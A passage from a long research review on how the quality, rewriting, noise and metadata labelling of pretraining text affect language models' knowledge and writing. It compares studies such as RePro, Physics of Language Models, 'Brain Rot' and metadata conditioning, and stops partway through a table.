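The freer the rewriter, the less a gain reveals about style. Yu and Xiong built RePro to restrict that freedom. They trained rewriters with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with the reward

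r = 3[Q(x′) − Q(x)] + M + S + L

Here x is the original, x′ is the rewrite and Q is a quality score assigned by a model. M is 1 if the two texts score at least 0.65 for similarity of meaning, S is 1 if they have the same structure, and L is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the original. Otherwise M, S and L are each 0.

Without the faithfulness terms, training quickly raised the quality score, but similarity, structure and length all got worse. A 400-million-parameter model trained on those rewrites scored 19.5 on 22 tests, compared with 21.7 for one trained on the faithful rewrites and 19.0 for one trained on originals alone. Text that a quality judge prefers is therefore not necessarily better training data.

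RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the originals' key points, but this check does not detect points that the rewrites added. A rewrite that kept all ten points of a page and added five more would get a perfect score. The length reward discourages large additions, though it still allows a rewrite to be a quarter longer than its source.

Yu and Xiong compared RePro with ReWire, with Wikipedia-style paraphrasing, and with ProX, a method that cleans pages using a fixed set of operations such as deletion and normalisation. Each new model trained on originals mixed with an equal amount of rewritten or edited text. The scores again run from 0 for guessing to 100:

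| Text added to the originals | 22 tests: 400M | 1.4B | 2.8B | World knowledge: 400M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 28.6 | 35.4 | 20.1 | 28.7 | 36.5 |
| Wikipedia-style | 19.5 | 28.3 | 34.0 | 20.1 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| ProX | 19.6 | 29.0 | 35.7 | 20.6 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| ReWire | 20.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 21.2 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| RePro (1-billion-parameter rewriter) | 21.7 | 29.7 | 36.7 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 37.2 |

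ProX is a useful comparison because deleting a menu or an advertisement can hardly add knowledge. Its gains of 0.5 to 0.9 points in world knowledge suggest that clutter makes pages slightly harder to learn from. But clutter is only one kind of poor writing, and ProX barely changes a badly explained paragraph.

ReWire beat this version of RePro on world knowledge at the two larger sizes, which Yu and Xiong attribute to facts added by ReWire's 70-billion-parameter rewriter. RePro with the 4-billion-parameter rewriter scored slightly higher than ReWire at the largest size, 37.8 to 37.7. When they also ran ReWire with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter and trained a 400-million-parameter model on the result, the gain in world knowledge fell from 1.1 points to 0.8. If the rewriter's knowledge were the only source of the gain, we might expect a larger fall, although a 4-billion-parameter model still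 knows much more than the model learning from it. The two versions also used different pools of web pages.

RePro's gains in world knowledge, from 0.7 to 1.9 points, are the best evidence here that better form helps a model learn facts. The gains are small, though, and part of them may come from variety. The baseline models were trained on the same originals about four times, while the RePro models were trained on twice as much distinct text about two times. A model may learn a fact better from two wordings than from one wording repeated, even if neither wording is better than the other. Adding more originals did not help at 1.4 billion parameters, where world knowledge fell slightly to 28.3, but those extra pages had lower quality scores.

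The poor results for the Wikipedia style also count against a simple link between polished prose and learning. Yu and Xiong suggest that the style harmed the largest model because the rewrites lacked variety and preserved less of the originals. They got better results when they added questions and answers about the best originals to the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. The 22-test score rose to 20.8 and world knowledge to 23.0, higher than with any method in the table. However, a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the questions and answers, and Yu and Xiong think much of the gain probably came from that model's knowledge.

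### Simple and complex versions of good text

In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) simplified text that was already well written, whereas all the projects described so far tried to improve their sources. They took 2 billion tokens of educational web pages and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each paragraph with shorter sentences and more common words. If a rewrite was much longer or shorter than its original, they removed both, so the two sets matched paragraph by paragraph. They then trained models of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters, on either the originals or the simplified versions.

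This design avoids two problems of the earlier studies. Each model saw only one version of the text, so neither benefited from a second wording, and neither version had been converted into questions.

When Velasco and Roque trained the models further on seven language-understanding tasks, the two versions came out almost equal. Average scores differed by less than one point at every size. They found larger differences when they tested the models directly, without extra training:

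| Test | Result across the six sizes |
|---|---|
| Supplementary grammar test | Simple text ahead at all six, by 0.7 to 3.1 points |
| Main grammar test | Each ahead at three |
| Basic world knowledge | Original text ahead at five, by up to 1.9 points |
| Keeping track of things mentioned in a text | Original text ahead at four, by up to 8.2 points |
| Easy school science questions | Original text ahead at five, by up to 7.0 points |

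Simple text therefore seems slightly better for learning grammar, and more complex text better for learning about the world and keeping track of things. These results are fragile because Velasco and Roque pretrained every model with the same random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary between runs. The tracking scores also change erratically with model size. At 256 million parameters, the model trained on the original text scores 29.7% and the one trained on the simpler text scores 22.6%. At 500 million, the scores are 20.8% and 22.1%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

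Simplifying can also remove content. In one of the paper's examples, a writer is sitting in an office, feeling bad about someone's comments, and the simplified version leaves out the office. That loss is trivial, but the simplified collection contains only 53% as many different words as the original, and some of the missing ones are probably names and technical terms. A model trained on it may therefore know less about the world. In ReWire, a capable rewriter creates the opposite problem by adding content.

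The study also provides little evidence about bad writing, because the original texts were complex but competently written. A simplified paragraph might be clearer than its source and still teach a model less.

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) is an extreme case of simple text, a collection of machine-written short stories restricted to words that three- and four-year-olds know. As Velasco and Roque recount, small models trained on it could write fluent and coherent prose. A model therefore doesn't need broad knowledge or a large network to write coherently if the world of its text is narrow enough. This result is compatible with both accounts of bad writing. A model of similar size trained on the web may ramble because it has too much to learn, as the missing-knowledge account suggests, or because it imitates careless web writing, which the children's stories did not contain.

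Another approach is to choose which pages a model trains on without rewriting them. *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) rates pages separately for qualities such as writing style, factual content and educational value, and selects training text by one rating at a time. But a page with excellent style usually covers a different subject from a page with poor style, so selecting by style also changes the content. Classifiers that favour encyclopedic writing have the same problem.

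### A control that would isolate style

The rewriting studies test what models know or how well they predict text. None of them grades the new models' prose, so they address only whether poorly written training text leaves models knowing less. A better experiment could measure both the models' knowledge and the quality of their prose.

It could start from a list of invented facts, for example about fictional people, as Abreu and colleagues did with their artificial experts. One rewriter would turn the same list into a clear version and a muddled version. The researchers would train two models from the same starting point, one on each version, with the same ordinary web text mixed in. Several details of this design would rule out other explanations:

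| Other explanation for a higher score | Control |
|---|---|
| The rewriter added knowledge | The facts are invented, so the rewriter knows nothing more about them |
| The rewriter corrected errors | Both versions contain the same claims, including any false ones |
| One version left facts out | A reader recovers the list from each version, and the researchers discard pairs that differ |
| One version resembled the test | Both are continuous prose of similar length, and the test uses a different format |
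| Two wordings teach more than one | Each model reads only one version, the same number of times |

A simpler experiment would have one model rewrite good web pages twice, once badly and once in clear prose, and then train a new model on each version. The comparison would be fair because the same model had written both. If the model trained on the bad versions learned less, knowledge added in the rewriting could not easily explain the difference. Missing content could, so the researchers would still need to check that the facts had survived.

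If the model trained on muddled text answered fewer questions about the invented facts, it might not have learned them. To test this, the researchers could give both models the start of a clear article, without the answers, and ask them to continue it. If the gap disappeared, the model trained on muddled text had learned the facts but was writing like its sources. If it remained under many such prompts, the muddled prose had probably kept the model from learning the facts. The ordinary web text in the mixture would have to include plenty of clear articles, so that both models could recognise a careful author from the opening.

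## Pretraining with junk text added

Rewriting a web page can help only if the page contains something worth learning, and much of the web doesn't. *Junk text* is training text that carries little usable knowledge, however it is written. Researchers have measured its effects by mixing known amounts of it with good text. They disagree about what counts as junk, and some kinds do far more damage than others.

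### Counting knowledge in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wanted to measure how much a model knows. Nobody has a list of the facts in a real web corpus, so they invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Every attribute was chosen at random except the working city, which is determined by the employer. A program wrote the biographies by picking one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences.

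Because the values are random, the researchers can measure exactly how much knowledge a model has stored. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a model that assigns all its probability to a person's correct date has stored log<sub>2</sub> 67,200, or about 16 bits. A model that splits its probability equally between the correct date and one other has stored about 15 bits, although half of its answers will be wrong. All the attributes of one person total 47.6 bits.

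The *capacity ratio* R is the number of bits a model has stored per parameter:

R = [N log<sub>2</sub>(N<sub>0</sub>/e<sup>p<sub>1</sub></sup>) + N log<sub>2</sub>(S<sub>0</sub>/e<sup>p<sub>2</sub></sup>)] / P

Here N is the number of people in the data, P the number of parameters, N<sub>0</sub> the number of possible names (160 million), and S<sub>0</sub> the number of possible combinations of attributes. p<sub>1</sub> is the model's average loss on a whole name, and p<sub>2</sub> is its average loss on all the attributes of a named person. If the model recalls the attributes perfectly, p<sub>2</sub> is 0 and each person adds the full 47.6 bits. If it guesses at random, e<sup>p<sub>2</sub></sup> equals S<sub>0</sub> and the attributes add nothing. The formula leaves out the template words, so it doesn't count a model's ability to write fluent sentences.

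Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They call each appearance an *exposure*, even if the wording differs. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

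They also tested whether the models could use what they had stored. After further training on questions and answers about half of the people, the models could answer most questions about the other half, unless they were at the limit of their capacity. This required varied wording. When each person had a single fixed biography, the models stored nearly as much, but earlier work by the same researchers found that such models could only complete the familiar sentence and could answer almost no questions. If the web states a fact in one much-copied sentence, a model may have stored it and still be unable to use it in any other context.

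### Seven eighths junk

In the junk experiment, one eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths came from biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so few of them appeared often enough for the model to learn their facts. With 200,000 useful people, each junk person would appear about 1.4 times by these proportions, although a footnote in the paper gives 0.2. Training took eight times as long as it would have without the junk, so the model saw the same amount of useful text.

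The model nevertheless stored about one twentieth as much useful knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li then tried more exposures, a different kind of junk, and a special token at the start of every useful biography. They express each result relative to a model trained on 100 exposures without junk. The last column below converts their factors to bits, taking that model's ratio as 1:

| Other seven eighths of the text | Exposures of each useful fact | Reduction in stored knowledge | Approximate bits per parameter |
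|---|---|---|---|
| Random junk (100 million people) | 100 | 20 times | 0.05 |
| Random junk | 300 | 3 times | 0.33 |
| Random junk | 600 | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
| Random junk | 1,000 | 1.3 times | 0.77 |
| Repetitive junk (1,000 people) | 100 | None | 1 |
| Random junk, useful text marked | 100 | 2 times | 0.5 |
| Random junk, useful text marked | 300 | None | 1 |

The figure for 1,000 exposures is less impressive than it looks, because that run took 80 times as much training as the baseline. A model trained without junk would have reached 2 bits per parameter after the same number of exposures.

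The junk biographies used the same templates as the useful ones and contained no mistakes. A model trained on this mixture would write fluent biographies with the wrong birthdays because the junk kept it from learning the right ones, not because it was imitating careless writing. The facts here were also fairly common, appearing 100 times in the training text, whereas Kalai and Vempala's theorem about unavoidable errors concerns facts that appear once.

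The junk mainly slowed the model's learning rather than filling up its memory. Allen-Zhu and Li describe what the model learned from the junk as negligible, and further training on the same mixture recovered much of the useful knowledge. Learning probably slowed because each junk biography shifts the parameters toward facts that will hardly appear again, which disturbs the parameters that record useful facts.

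Repetitive junk stops causing such shifts early in training. The names and attributes of 1,000 people come to about 65,000 bits, which would fit in about 32,000 parameters. Once a model has learned them, it predicts the repeated facts almost perfectly, so further repetition changes it very little. Those of the 100 million people come to about 4.8 billion bits. Storing them would take about 2.4 billion parameters, several times as many as the largest model had, and about 1,000 exposures to each person.

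On the real web, a product page with a unique serial number resembles the random junk, and a widely repeated fact, such as that Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa, resembles the repetitive junk. Spam is often repetitive too. A page that is worthless to a reader may therefore do little harm to a model, while a tidy page of obscure details makes it harder for the model to learn everything else.

The special token contains no information about any person, and nobody told the model that it marked useful text. But the facts after the token repeated, so training could strengthen the link between names and facts in marked text and leave it weak elsewhere. Unlike a cue in a prompt, the token changed how much the model learned during pretraining. Marking each piece of junk with its own token also worked. On real pages, a web domain such as wikipedia.org could serve as the mark.

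### Models trained on random tokens

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict this result. Both trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages with 8 to 9 billion tokens, to which they added random noise.

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues inserted sequences of random tokens into the training data to simulate the gibberish that decoding errors and broken websites leave in web data. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when this noise made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. The models trained with noise predicted text from arXiv and Wikipedia slightly better than the model trained without it.

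The researchers explain this with an assumption that no beginning of a text could come from both sources. Real pages do not start with gibberish, and gibberish does not turn into a real page. The training loss then splits into two separate parts:

L(mixture) = α L(noise) + (1 − α) L(clean)

Here α is the share of noise. An exact predictor could minimise both parts at once, so noise would not affect its predictions of clean text. A real model has limited capacity and training time, so its predictions of clean text get slightly worse. The same argument explains how a model can learn French without forgetting English.

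Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, used a harsher kind of noise. They replaced up to half of the tokens the model had to predict with random tokens from the whole vocabulary. They also lengthened training so that every model saw the same amount of correct text. With half of those tokens replaced, the loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

Peng and Jin call this increase of 0.72 in the loss modest, but it doubles the perplexity, from about 18 to 36. Much of the increase probably comes from imitating the random text. If a model cannot tell which targets are random, its best strategy is to give half of its probability to random tokens at every position. This halves the probability of the correct tokens, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. This explanation is an inference from the published figures, not a claim in the paper. If it is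 right, the model mixes in as much noise as its training data contained and otherwise predicts clean text almost as well as before.

At a temperature of 1, half the tokens such a model writes would be random, making its output unreadable. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce the chance of a random token to less than one in a thousand in most positions, because the noise is spread over some 50,000 tokens that each have a tiny probability. The unreadable output would be an extreme case of the imitation account, in which a model has learned to write normally but still writes gibberish.

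The same calculation shows how much a model benefits from recognising noise. If 20% of the training data is noise the model can't recognise, the loss should rise by 0.22, or nearly 8% of Peng and Jin's baseline. Ru and colleagues measured an increase of only about 1%, presumably because a model can tell from a few random tokens that more will follow. The special token in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment may have helped for a related reason, since junk biographies look exactly like useful ones without it.

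### What the average loss leaves out

The studies also measured different things. Average loss mostly reflects grammar and common phrases, since few tokens in ordinary text depend on a specific fact. Suppose one token in 200 does, and a model forgets so many facts that its loss on those tokens rises from 0.1 to 5. Its average loss would rise by about 0.025, which is less than 1% of a typical value for GPT-2. A model could therefore forget many facts and still show an increase as small as the one Ru and colleagues found.

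| Study | Junk | Share of training text | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that hardly recur | 87.5% | Facts stored | Falls by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about 1,000 people, repeated | 87.5% | Facts stored | None |
| Ru and colleagues | Sequences of random tokens | 20% | Average loss | Rises by about 1% |
| Peng and Jin | Random targets in real text | 50% | Average loss | Rises by 25% |

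Ru and colleagues did run some further tests, in which a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to judge film reviews, product reviews and newsgroup posts. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% noise. These tasks require a sense of tone and topic but little factual knowledge. One result shows again that average loss can mislead. A different kind of noise, concentrated on a narrow range of tokens, did less harm to the loss on clean text than the ordinary noise did, but lowered accuracy to 69.8%. (With a slightly more powerful classifier, most of this difference disappeared.)

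Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because 124 million parameters is within the range that Allen-Zhu and Li tested. The share of junk may explain part of it. Allen-Zhu and Li did not publish results for 20% junk, and the damage might be much smaller at that level.

Peng and Jin offer a mechanism that helps reconcile the results. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Peng and Jin found that correct examples push largely the same way, with an average similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical. Corrupted examples push in unrelated directions, with a similarity close to 0, so they largely cancel out when averaged over many examples. With half the data corrupted, the correct signal was 3.0 times as strong as the noise in batches of four examples and 3.8 times as strong in batches of eight. In the noisiest training runs, the model failed to learn until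 Peng and Jin made the batches 12 times larger.

Averaging preserves what many examples have in common. These measurements were taken before training began, when the common signal was probably mostly word frequency. But a model gets a signal about one invented person's birthday only when that person's biography comes up, and no other biography reinforces it. Noise that averages out when a model learns grammar may therefore still prevent it from learning a rare fact. None of these studies tested this directly, by adding random tokens to the biographies and counting the facts the model still learned.

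Random errors are also the easiest kind to average out. Peng and Jin trained translation and summarisation models on examples in which half of the target texts came from a partly trained version of the model. These errors were less random, and the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summaries. When they gave an image classifier systematically wrong labels, its accuracy collapsed. This agrees with the small-model experiments, in which consistent false rules survived training but random errors did not. Popular misconceptions are consistent errors, so GPT-2's robustness to random tokens does not show that models are robust to misconceptions.

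Ru and colleagues write that longer training on low-quality data typically makes a model worse. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, longer training lessened the harm, and the reduction in knowledge capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.3 as exposures increased. That is compatible with *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, where unfiltered web text overtook filtered text after enough passes. But the harm is greatest for developers who can train for only a few passes.

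### Further training on popular tweets

Random biographies and random tokens are artificial. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used real posts from Twitter/X, and started from finished assistant models instead of training new ones. The name comes from a popular term for the mental effects of too much trivial online content. They took posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways:

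- **By engagement:** junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts have more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- **By content:** GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each post. Junk included conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait and boasts about an enviable lifestyle, and the control posts were accurate or thoughtful. Three human judges agreed with the model on 76% of a sample.

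Each set contained about 1.22 million tokens, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining. The researchers trained four models on each set for three passes, then on 5,000 example answers from a public dataset called Alpaca, to restore their ability to follow instructions. The tests included school science questions, for which the model had to think step by step, and RULER, a set of exercises in finding and combining information in long texts. Scores are percentages, with the control first and junk second:

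| Model | Science, by engagement | Science, by content | Long texts, by engagement | Long texts, by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 76.6 → 67.7 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 93.8 → 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 88.6 → 86.0 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 93.6 → 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 41.3 → 41.0 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 74.4 → 71.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 90.4 → 89.7 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 95.4 → 95.3 |

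Junk lowered every score in the table, but often by very little. The large drops in the paper's abstract come from Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four models. When junk was defined by engagement, that model's scores generally fell as the share of junk rose. When junk was defined by content, replacing a fifth of it with control posts was enough to raise the model's scores to about the control level.

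Short popular posts thus did more harm than posts that a judge considered bad. Shortness and popularity both contributed. When the researchers selected Llama's training posts by length alone, the gap between control and junk was 10.0 points in science and 16.9 on long texts. When they selected by popularity alone, the gaps were 16.6 and 13.7. It is unclear why popularity mattered so much, since it was almost unrelated to length and only weakly related to the quality label. The engagement junk did contain more anger, more negative sentiment and more writers talking about themselves than its control.

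Further training can damage an assistant model whatever the text is. Xing and colleagues therefore also trained Llama on ordinary web pages from C4 and on a random sample of tweets:

| Text for further training | Science, with reasoning | Science, direct answer | Long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 47.5 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 45.2 | 90.3 |
| Long, unpopular tweets | 72.1 | 46.2 | 89.7 |
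| Random tweets | 66.8 | 42.3 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 41.6 | 71.0 |

Ordinary web pages lowered the first score by 10.6 points, and short popular tweets lowered it by 20.0, so more than half of the decline in reasoning also occurs with ordinary text. The decline on long texts is much more specific to tweets, which lowered that score by 22.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the web pages. The control posts matter even more for the paper's most striking claim, that junk gives models "dark traits". Llama's score for psychopathy on a personality test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 with junk, but it also rose to 39.7 with the control posts.

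A larger model, Llama 3 70B, also scored 5 points lower on the harder science questions after training on the engagement junk, although the comparison was with the original model, not with one trained on control posts.

### Lost knowledge or a habit of short answers

A model that has just been trained on a million tokens of very short posts might have learned to write very short answers. On the imitation account, it still has its knowledge of school science but now predicts text like a popular tweeter's, which leaves out the steps behind an answer.

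The errors support this view. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the wrong answers to science questions by type. After training on the engagement junk, 74.8% of Llama's failures contained no reasoning, and another 10.6% contained reasoning without a plan. Only 11.8% contained a factual error. However, the classification could find factual errors only in answers that included some reasoning. If a model has forgotten a fact and just writes "B", the mistake is counted as missing reasoning. The figures are therefore evidence that the model stopped reasoning, but not that it still had the knowledge.

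The direct-answer test is more informative because a habit of skipping reasoning can't hurt a model that gives no reasoning anyway. On that test, training on junk lowered scores by 4.6 points relative to training on the control posts, compared with 14.9 points when the model had to reason. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the missing reasoning, and a smaller part from something else, which could be lost knowledge. The two drops are not strictly comparable, since the direct-answer scores started much lower.

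The long-text exercises put all the necessary information in the prompt, so forgotten facts cannot explain the decline there. The model may have become worse at keeping track of information, which would still count as missing knowledge in the broad sense, or worse at following instructions. Training on 5,000 example answers narrowed the gap between control and junk on these exercises from 51.1 points to 19.1. A few thousand examples could hardly have taught the model a new ability, so much of the original gap was probably due to habit. On the harder science questions with direct answers, the gap grew from 5.2 points to 7.1 after training on the same examples.

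The attempts to repair the damaged Llama model are harder to interpret. When it criticised and revised its own answers, it skipped fewer steps but made even more mistakes, which suggests that the damage was more than a habit of brevity. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism instead, the damaged model skipped steps about as often as the original after six rounds, and many of its answers improved. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so it may have supplied knowledge that the damaged model lacked.

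More training helped only partly. With 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 5,000, the model remained 17.3 points below the original in science with reasoning and 9 points below on long texts. Training on clean web text before the example answers helped less. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is more than a mismatch of format.

The choice of repair data weakens that conclusion. The 50,000 examples contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but averaged only about 117 tokens each, including the question. Examples that short contain little step-by-step reasoning, so they are poorly suited to training a model to stop skipping it. They were better suited to the long-text exercises, which mainly require a model to follow instructions and copy the right words. The model recovered 14 of the 23 points it had lost on those exercises, but fewer than 3 of the 20 it had lost in science.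 Training on a similar number of long worked solutions, from subjects other than school science, would be a fairer test of whether the model still had the knowledge.

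## Changing the prompt, the source label or the sampling of a trained model

Rewording a prompt doesn't change a trained model's parameters. If changing only the prompt produces a better answer, and the new prompt contains no part of that answer, the model already had the knowledge. In 2020 Gwern turned this into a rule for people testing GPT-3: sampling can prove that a model has knowledge but not that it lacks it. A failure may only mean that the tester chose a poor prompt, so critics should ask whether any prompt works instead of relying on one.

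One of Gwern's examples was a test in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers had reported a score below the 50% expected from guessing, and better prompts raised it above 70%.

The rule is sound, but it makes a claim of hidden knowledge very hard to refute, because there is always another prompt to try. Trying many prompts also makes a high score by chance more likely. Suppose a model guesses on 100 two-choice questions. It should score about 50% with one prompt, but its best score across 50 prompts would be about 61% if the guesses are independent. A tester who finds a prompt that scores well therefore has to check it on new questions.

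### The GPT-3 sorting test

In a comment on nost's draft, janus, another early experimenter with GPT-3, reported how often the model correctly sorted lists of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain request in English, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% with a prompt in the style of Python documentation and no examples. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 ways, so even 28% is far above chance.

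The Python prompt added no information about how to sort. janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but failed to use the ability under the other prompts. janus did not know whether the plain request led the model to use a different, worse method or a corrupted version of the same one.

The imitation account could explain the gain from the Python format, since programming documentation usually shows correct output and casual prose is less reliable. But the format may simply have made the request clearer. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, suggested that examples in a prompt often help GPT-3 to locate a task it has already learned, and showed that prompts without examples can do much better than prompts with them. Similarly, nost reports that when GPT-3 failed without examples in janus's translation tests, it often hadn't attempted a translation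 and had written a blank line or another French phrase. In those cases it had missed the request rather than imitated a bad translator. We can't tell from the sorting scores how much of the gain came from a clearer task and how much from a more competent implied author.

The result also depends on the model. In a later repetition, davinci-002, a newer OpenAI base model, sorted five numbers almost perfectly with every prompt. With ten numbers, it scored about 60% on both the plain request and the Python prompt, but only about 25% after 32 examples. On other tasks, including question answering and summarisation, three GPT models of the early 2020s did no better with code prompts than with ordinary text, with few exceptions.

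Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that reordering the same few examples in a prompt could take a model from nearly random guessing to nearly the best results of the time. Reordering adds no facts and doesn't obviously suggest that a better writer wrote the prompt, so a low score from one prompt was weak evidence about what these models knew.

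Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters on examples of a single task, avoids the need to find the right wording for a prompt. nost noted that fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well as prompted GPT-3 on most of the tests in the original GPT-3 paper. Either GPT-3's extra size had added very little, or the prompts had failed to bring out much of what it could do. Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as bring out existing ones, but nost doubted that it taught much here, because adjusting only a small set of parameters works about as well as adjusting all of them. According to a later note in the draft, a method that optimises the prompt itself made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

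### Source labels

Developers can also teach a model to respond to a cue. Gao and colleagues' method, which they call metadata conditioning, puts a *source label*, such as the domain name en.wikipedia.org, before each training document. The loss counts only the document's tokens, so the model learns to use the label but not to write it. The last 10% of the training text has no labels, so that the model also works without them.

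Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. They then gave it questions without any solved examples, and placed a label from either 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site, before each question:

| Test | No label | 4chan label | Fact Monster label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
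| Elementary science facts | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |
| School science, easier set | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| School science, harder set | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |

With about 1,000 questions per test, the 1.1-point drop in the first row could easily be noise, but the 6.2-point rise is much less likely to be. The name of a trivia site doesn't contain the answers, so some of the model's wrong answers without a label came from something other than missing knowledge.

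The Fact Monster label also suggests a quiz, so it may have helped by indicating what kind of answer should follow rather than by steering the model away from imitating careless authors. Five solved examples, which make the format obvious, raised the unlabelled score on the commonsense questions from 54.7% to 63.8%. Adding a label to the examples raised it only to 65.2%. A fairer comparison would use the labels of two quiz sites, one known for good answers and the other for bad ones.

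Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable site name, such as factquizmaster.com, for each of ten tests, without trying out alternatives. When the prompt included solved examples, adding these names raised the average score of the model trained with source labels from 56.7% to 57.2%, and that of an ordinarily trained model from 55.7% to 55.8%.

The ordinary model may have known more than its score showed. It had not learned that a site name in this position describes the text that follows, so the label was a weak cue. Wikipedia's domain name still made both models' text less toxic, but the effect was larger for the label-trained model. When a cue brings no improvement, it helps to check first whether it changes the output at all.

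Training with labels can also hide a model's ability. When Gao and colleagues trained a model with labels throughout and tested it without them, it scored 37.2% on the commonsense questions. Guessing would score 20%, and the ordinary model scored 64.8%. A version that had no labels in the last 10% of its training scored 63.8%. It could have learned something from the 16 billion tokens in that last stage, but probably not enough to explain most of the 27-point difference.

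Training with source labels may improve a model's knowledge as well as make it easier to steer. Without a label, the label-trained model averaged 56.7%, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens, which is 50% more text. Replacing each site name with a random string gave the same average, so the benefit during training seems to come from grouping documents by source rather than from what the names mean. The special token in the junk experiment, which also had no meaning, helped in a similar way. Steering the finished model still requires readable names, because nobody could invent a new random string that means "reliable trivia site".

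These comparisons rest on one full training run each. Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run on three different sets of text, and the average score varied by only 0.1 points. This does not measure variation from the first nine tenths.

### Labels for quality

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the training gain. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Gao and colleagues' method averaged 46.7% over nine tests with solved examples in the prompt, the same as ordinary training. The data, the model and the testing software all differed from the original, and any of them could explain the different result. A variant that included the full page address for all but a random 10% of documents did better, but mainly when the prompt contained solved examples. It scored 47.8%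 with them and 46.9% without, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training in both cases.

They also tested the imitation account more directly by labelling training documents with a quality score and later putting "Quality Score: 5", the highest value, before each test question. This raised the average from 46.6% to 47.0%, only 0.3 points above the ordinary model. Labels for the topic and type of page raised the average twice as much, from 46.7% to 47.5%. On commonsense questions, the quality label raised the score from 41.0% to 44.3%, but the ordinary model had scored 45.1% with no label. The label seems to have restored some of the accuracy lost by training with labels.

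This is weak evidence against the imitation account, because the corpus included only pages with a score of at least 3, which left the model little bad writing to stop imitating. The scores also measured educational value rather than accuracy.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the three quality levels with scores at least ten times finer. The three levels had given no benefit, but with the finer scores the model matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and finished at 47.3%. If labels worked by separating good writers from bad, three levels should have captured much of that benefit. Like the result with random strings, this suggests that a label helps mainly by sorting documents into small groups.

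The same team examined which part of a web address matters. The last part often summarises the page. Training loss fell faster with full addresses, which the team attributes partly to copying. An address that ends in "how-wings-produce-lift" gives the model information about the content as well as the source. Such an address can't be used to distinguish imitation from missing knowledge, because it supplies some of the facts.

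They also trained classifiers to identify which of 13 authors wrote each of 2,157 *Guardian* articles, using a model's internal activity at no later than the 100th token. In the later layers, the classifiers were right every time. This shows that a language model can pick up a good deal about who is writing from a short piece of real prose, though the authors' favourite subjects may have helped, and identifying a writer is different from judging how competent the writer is.

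### When labels make short prompts harder

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, found a drawback to training with labels. They generated text from artificial grammars, whose rules expand one symbol into two or three others until a full sequence appears. Each grammar had five levels of rules, and the program chose one of two rule sets at random for each level, which gives 32 possible grammars.

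Half of the training sequences began with labels that revealed some or all of these five choices. The other half, like every prompt in the test, had blanks in their place. The researchers gave each model the start of a sequence and measured how often it completed the sequence grammatically:

| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
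| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
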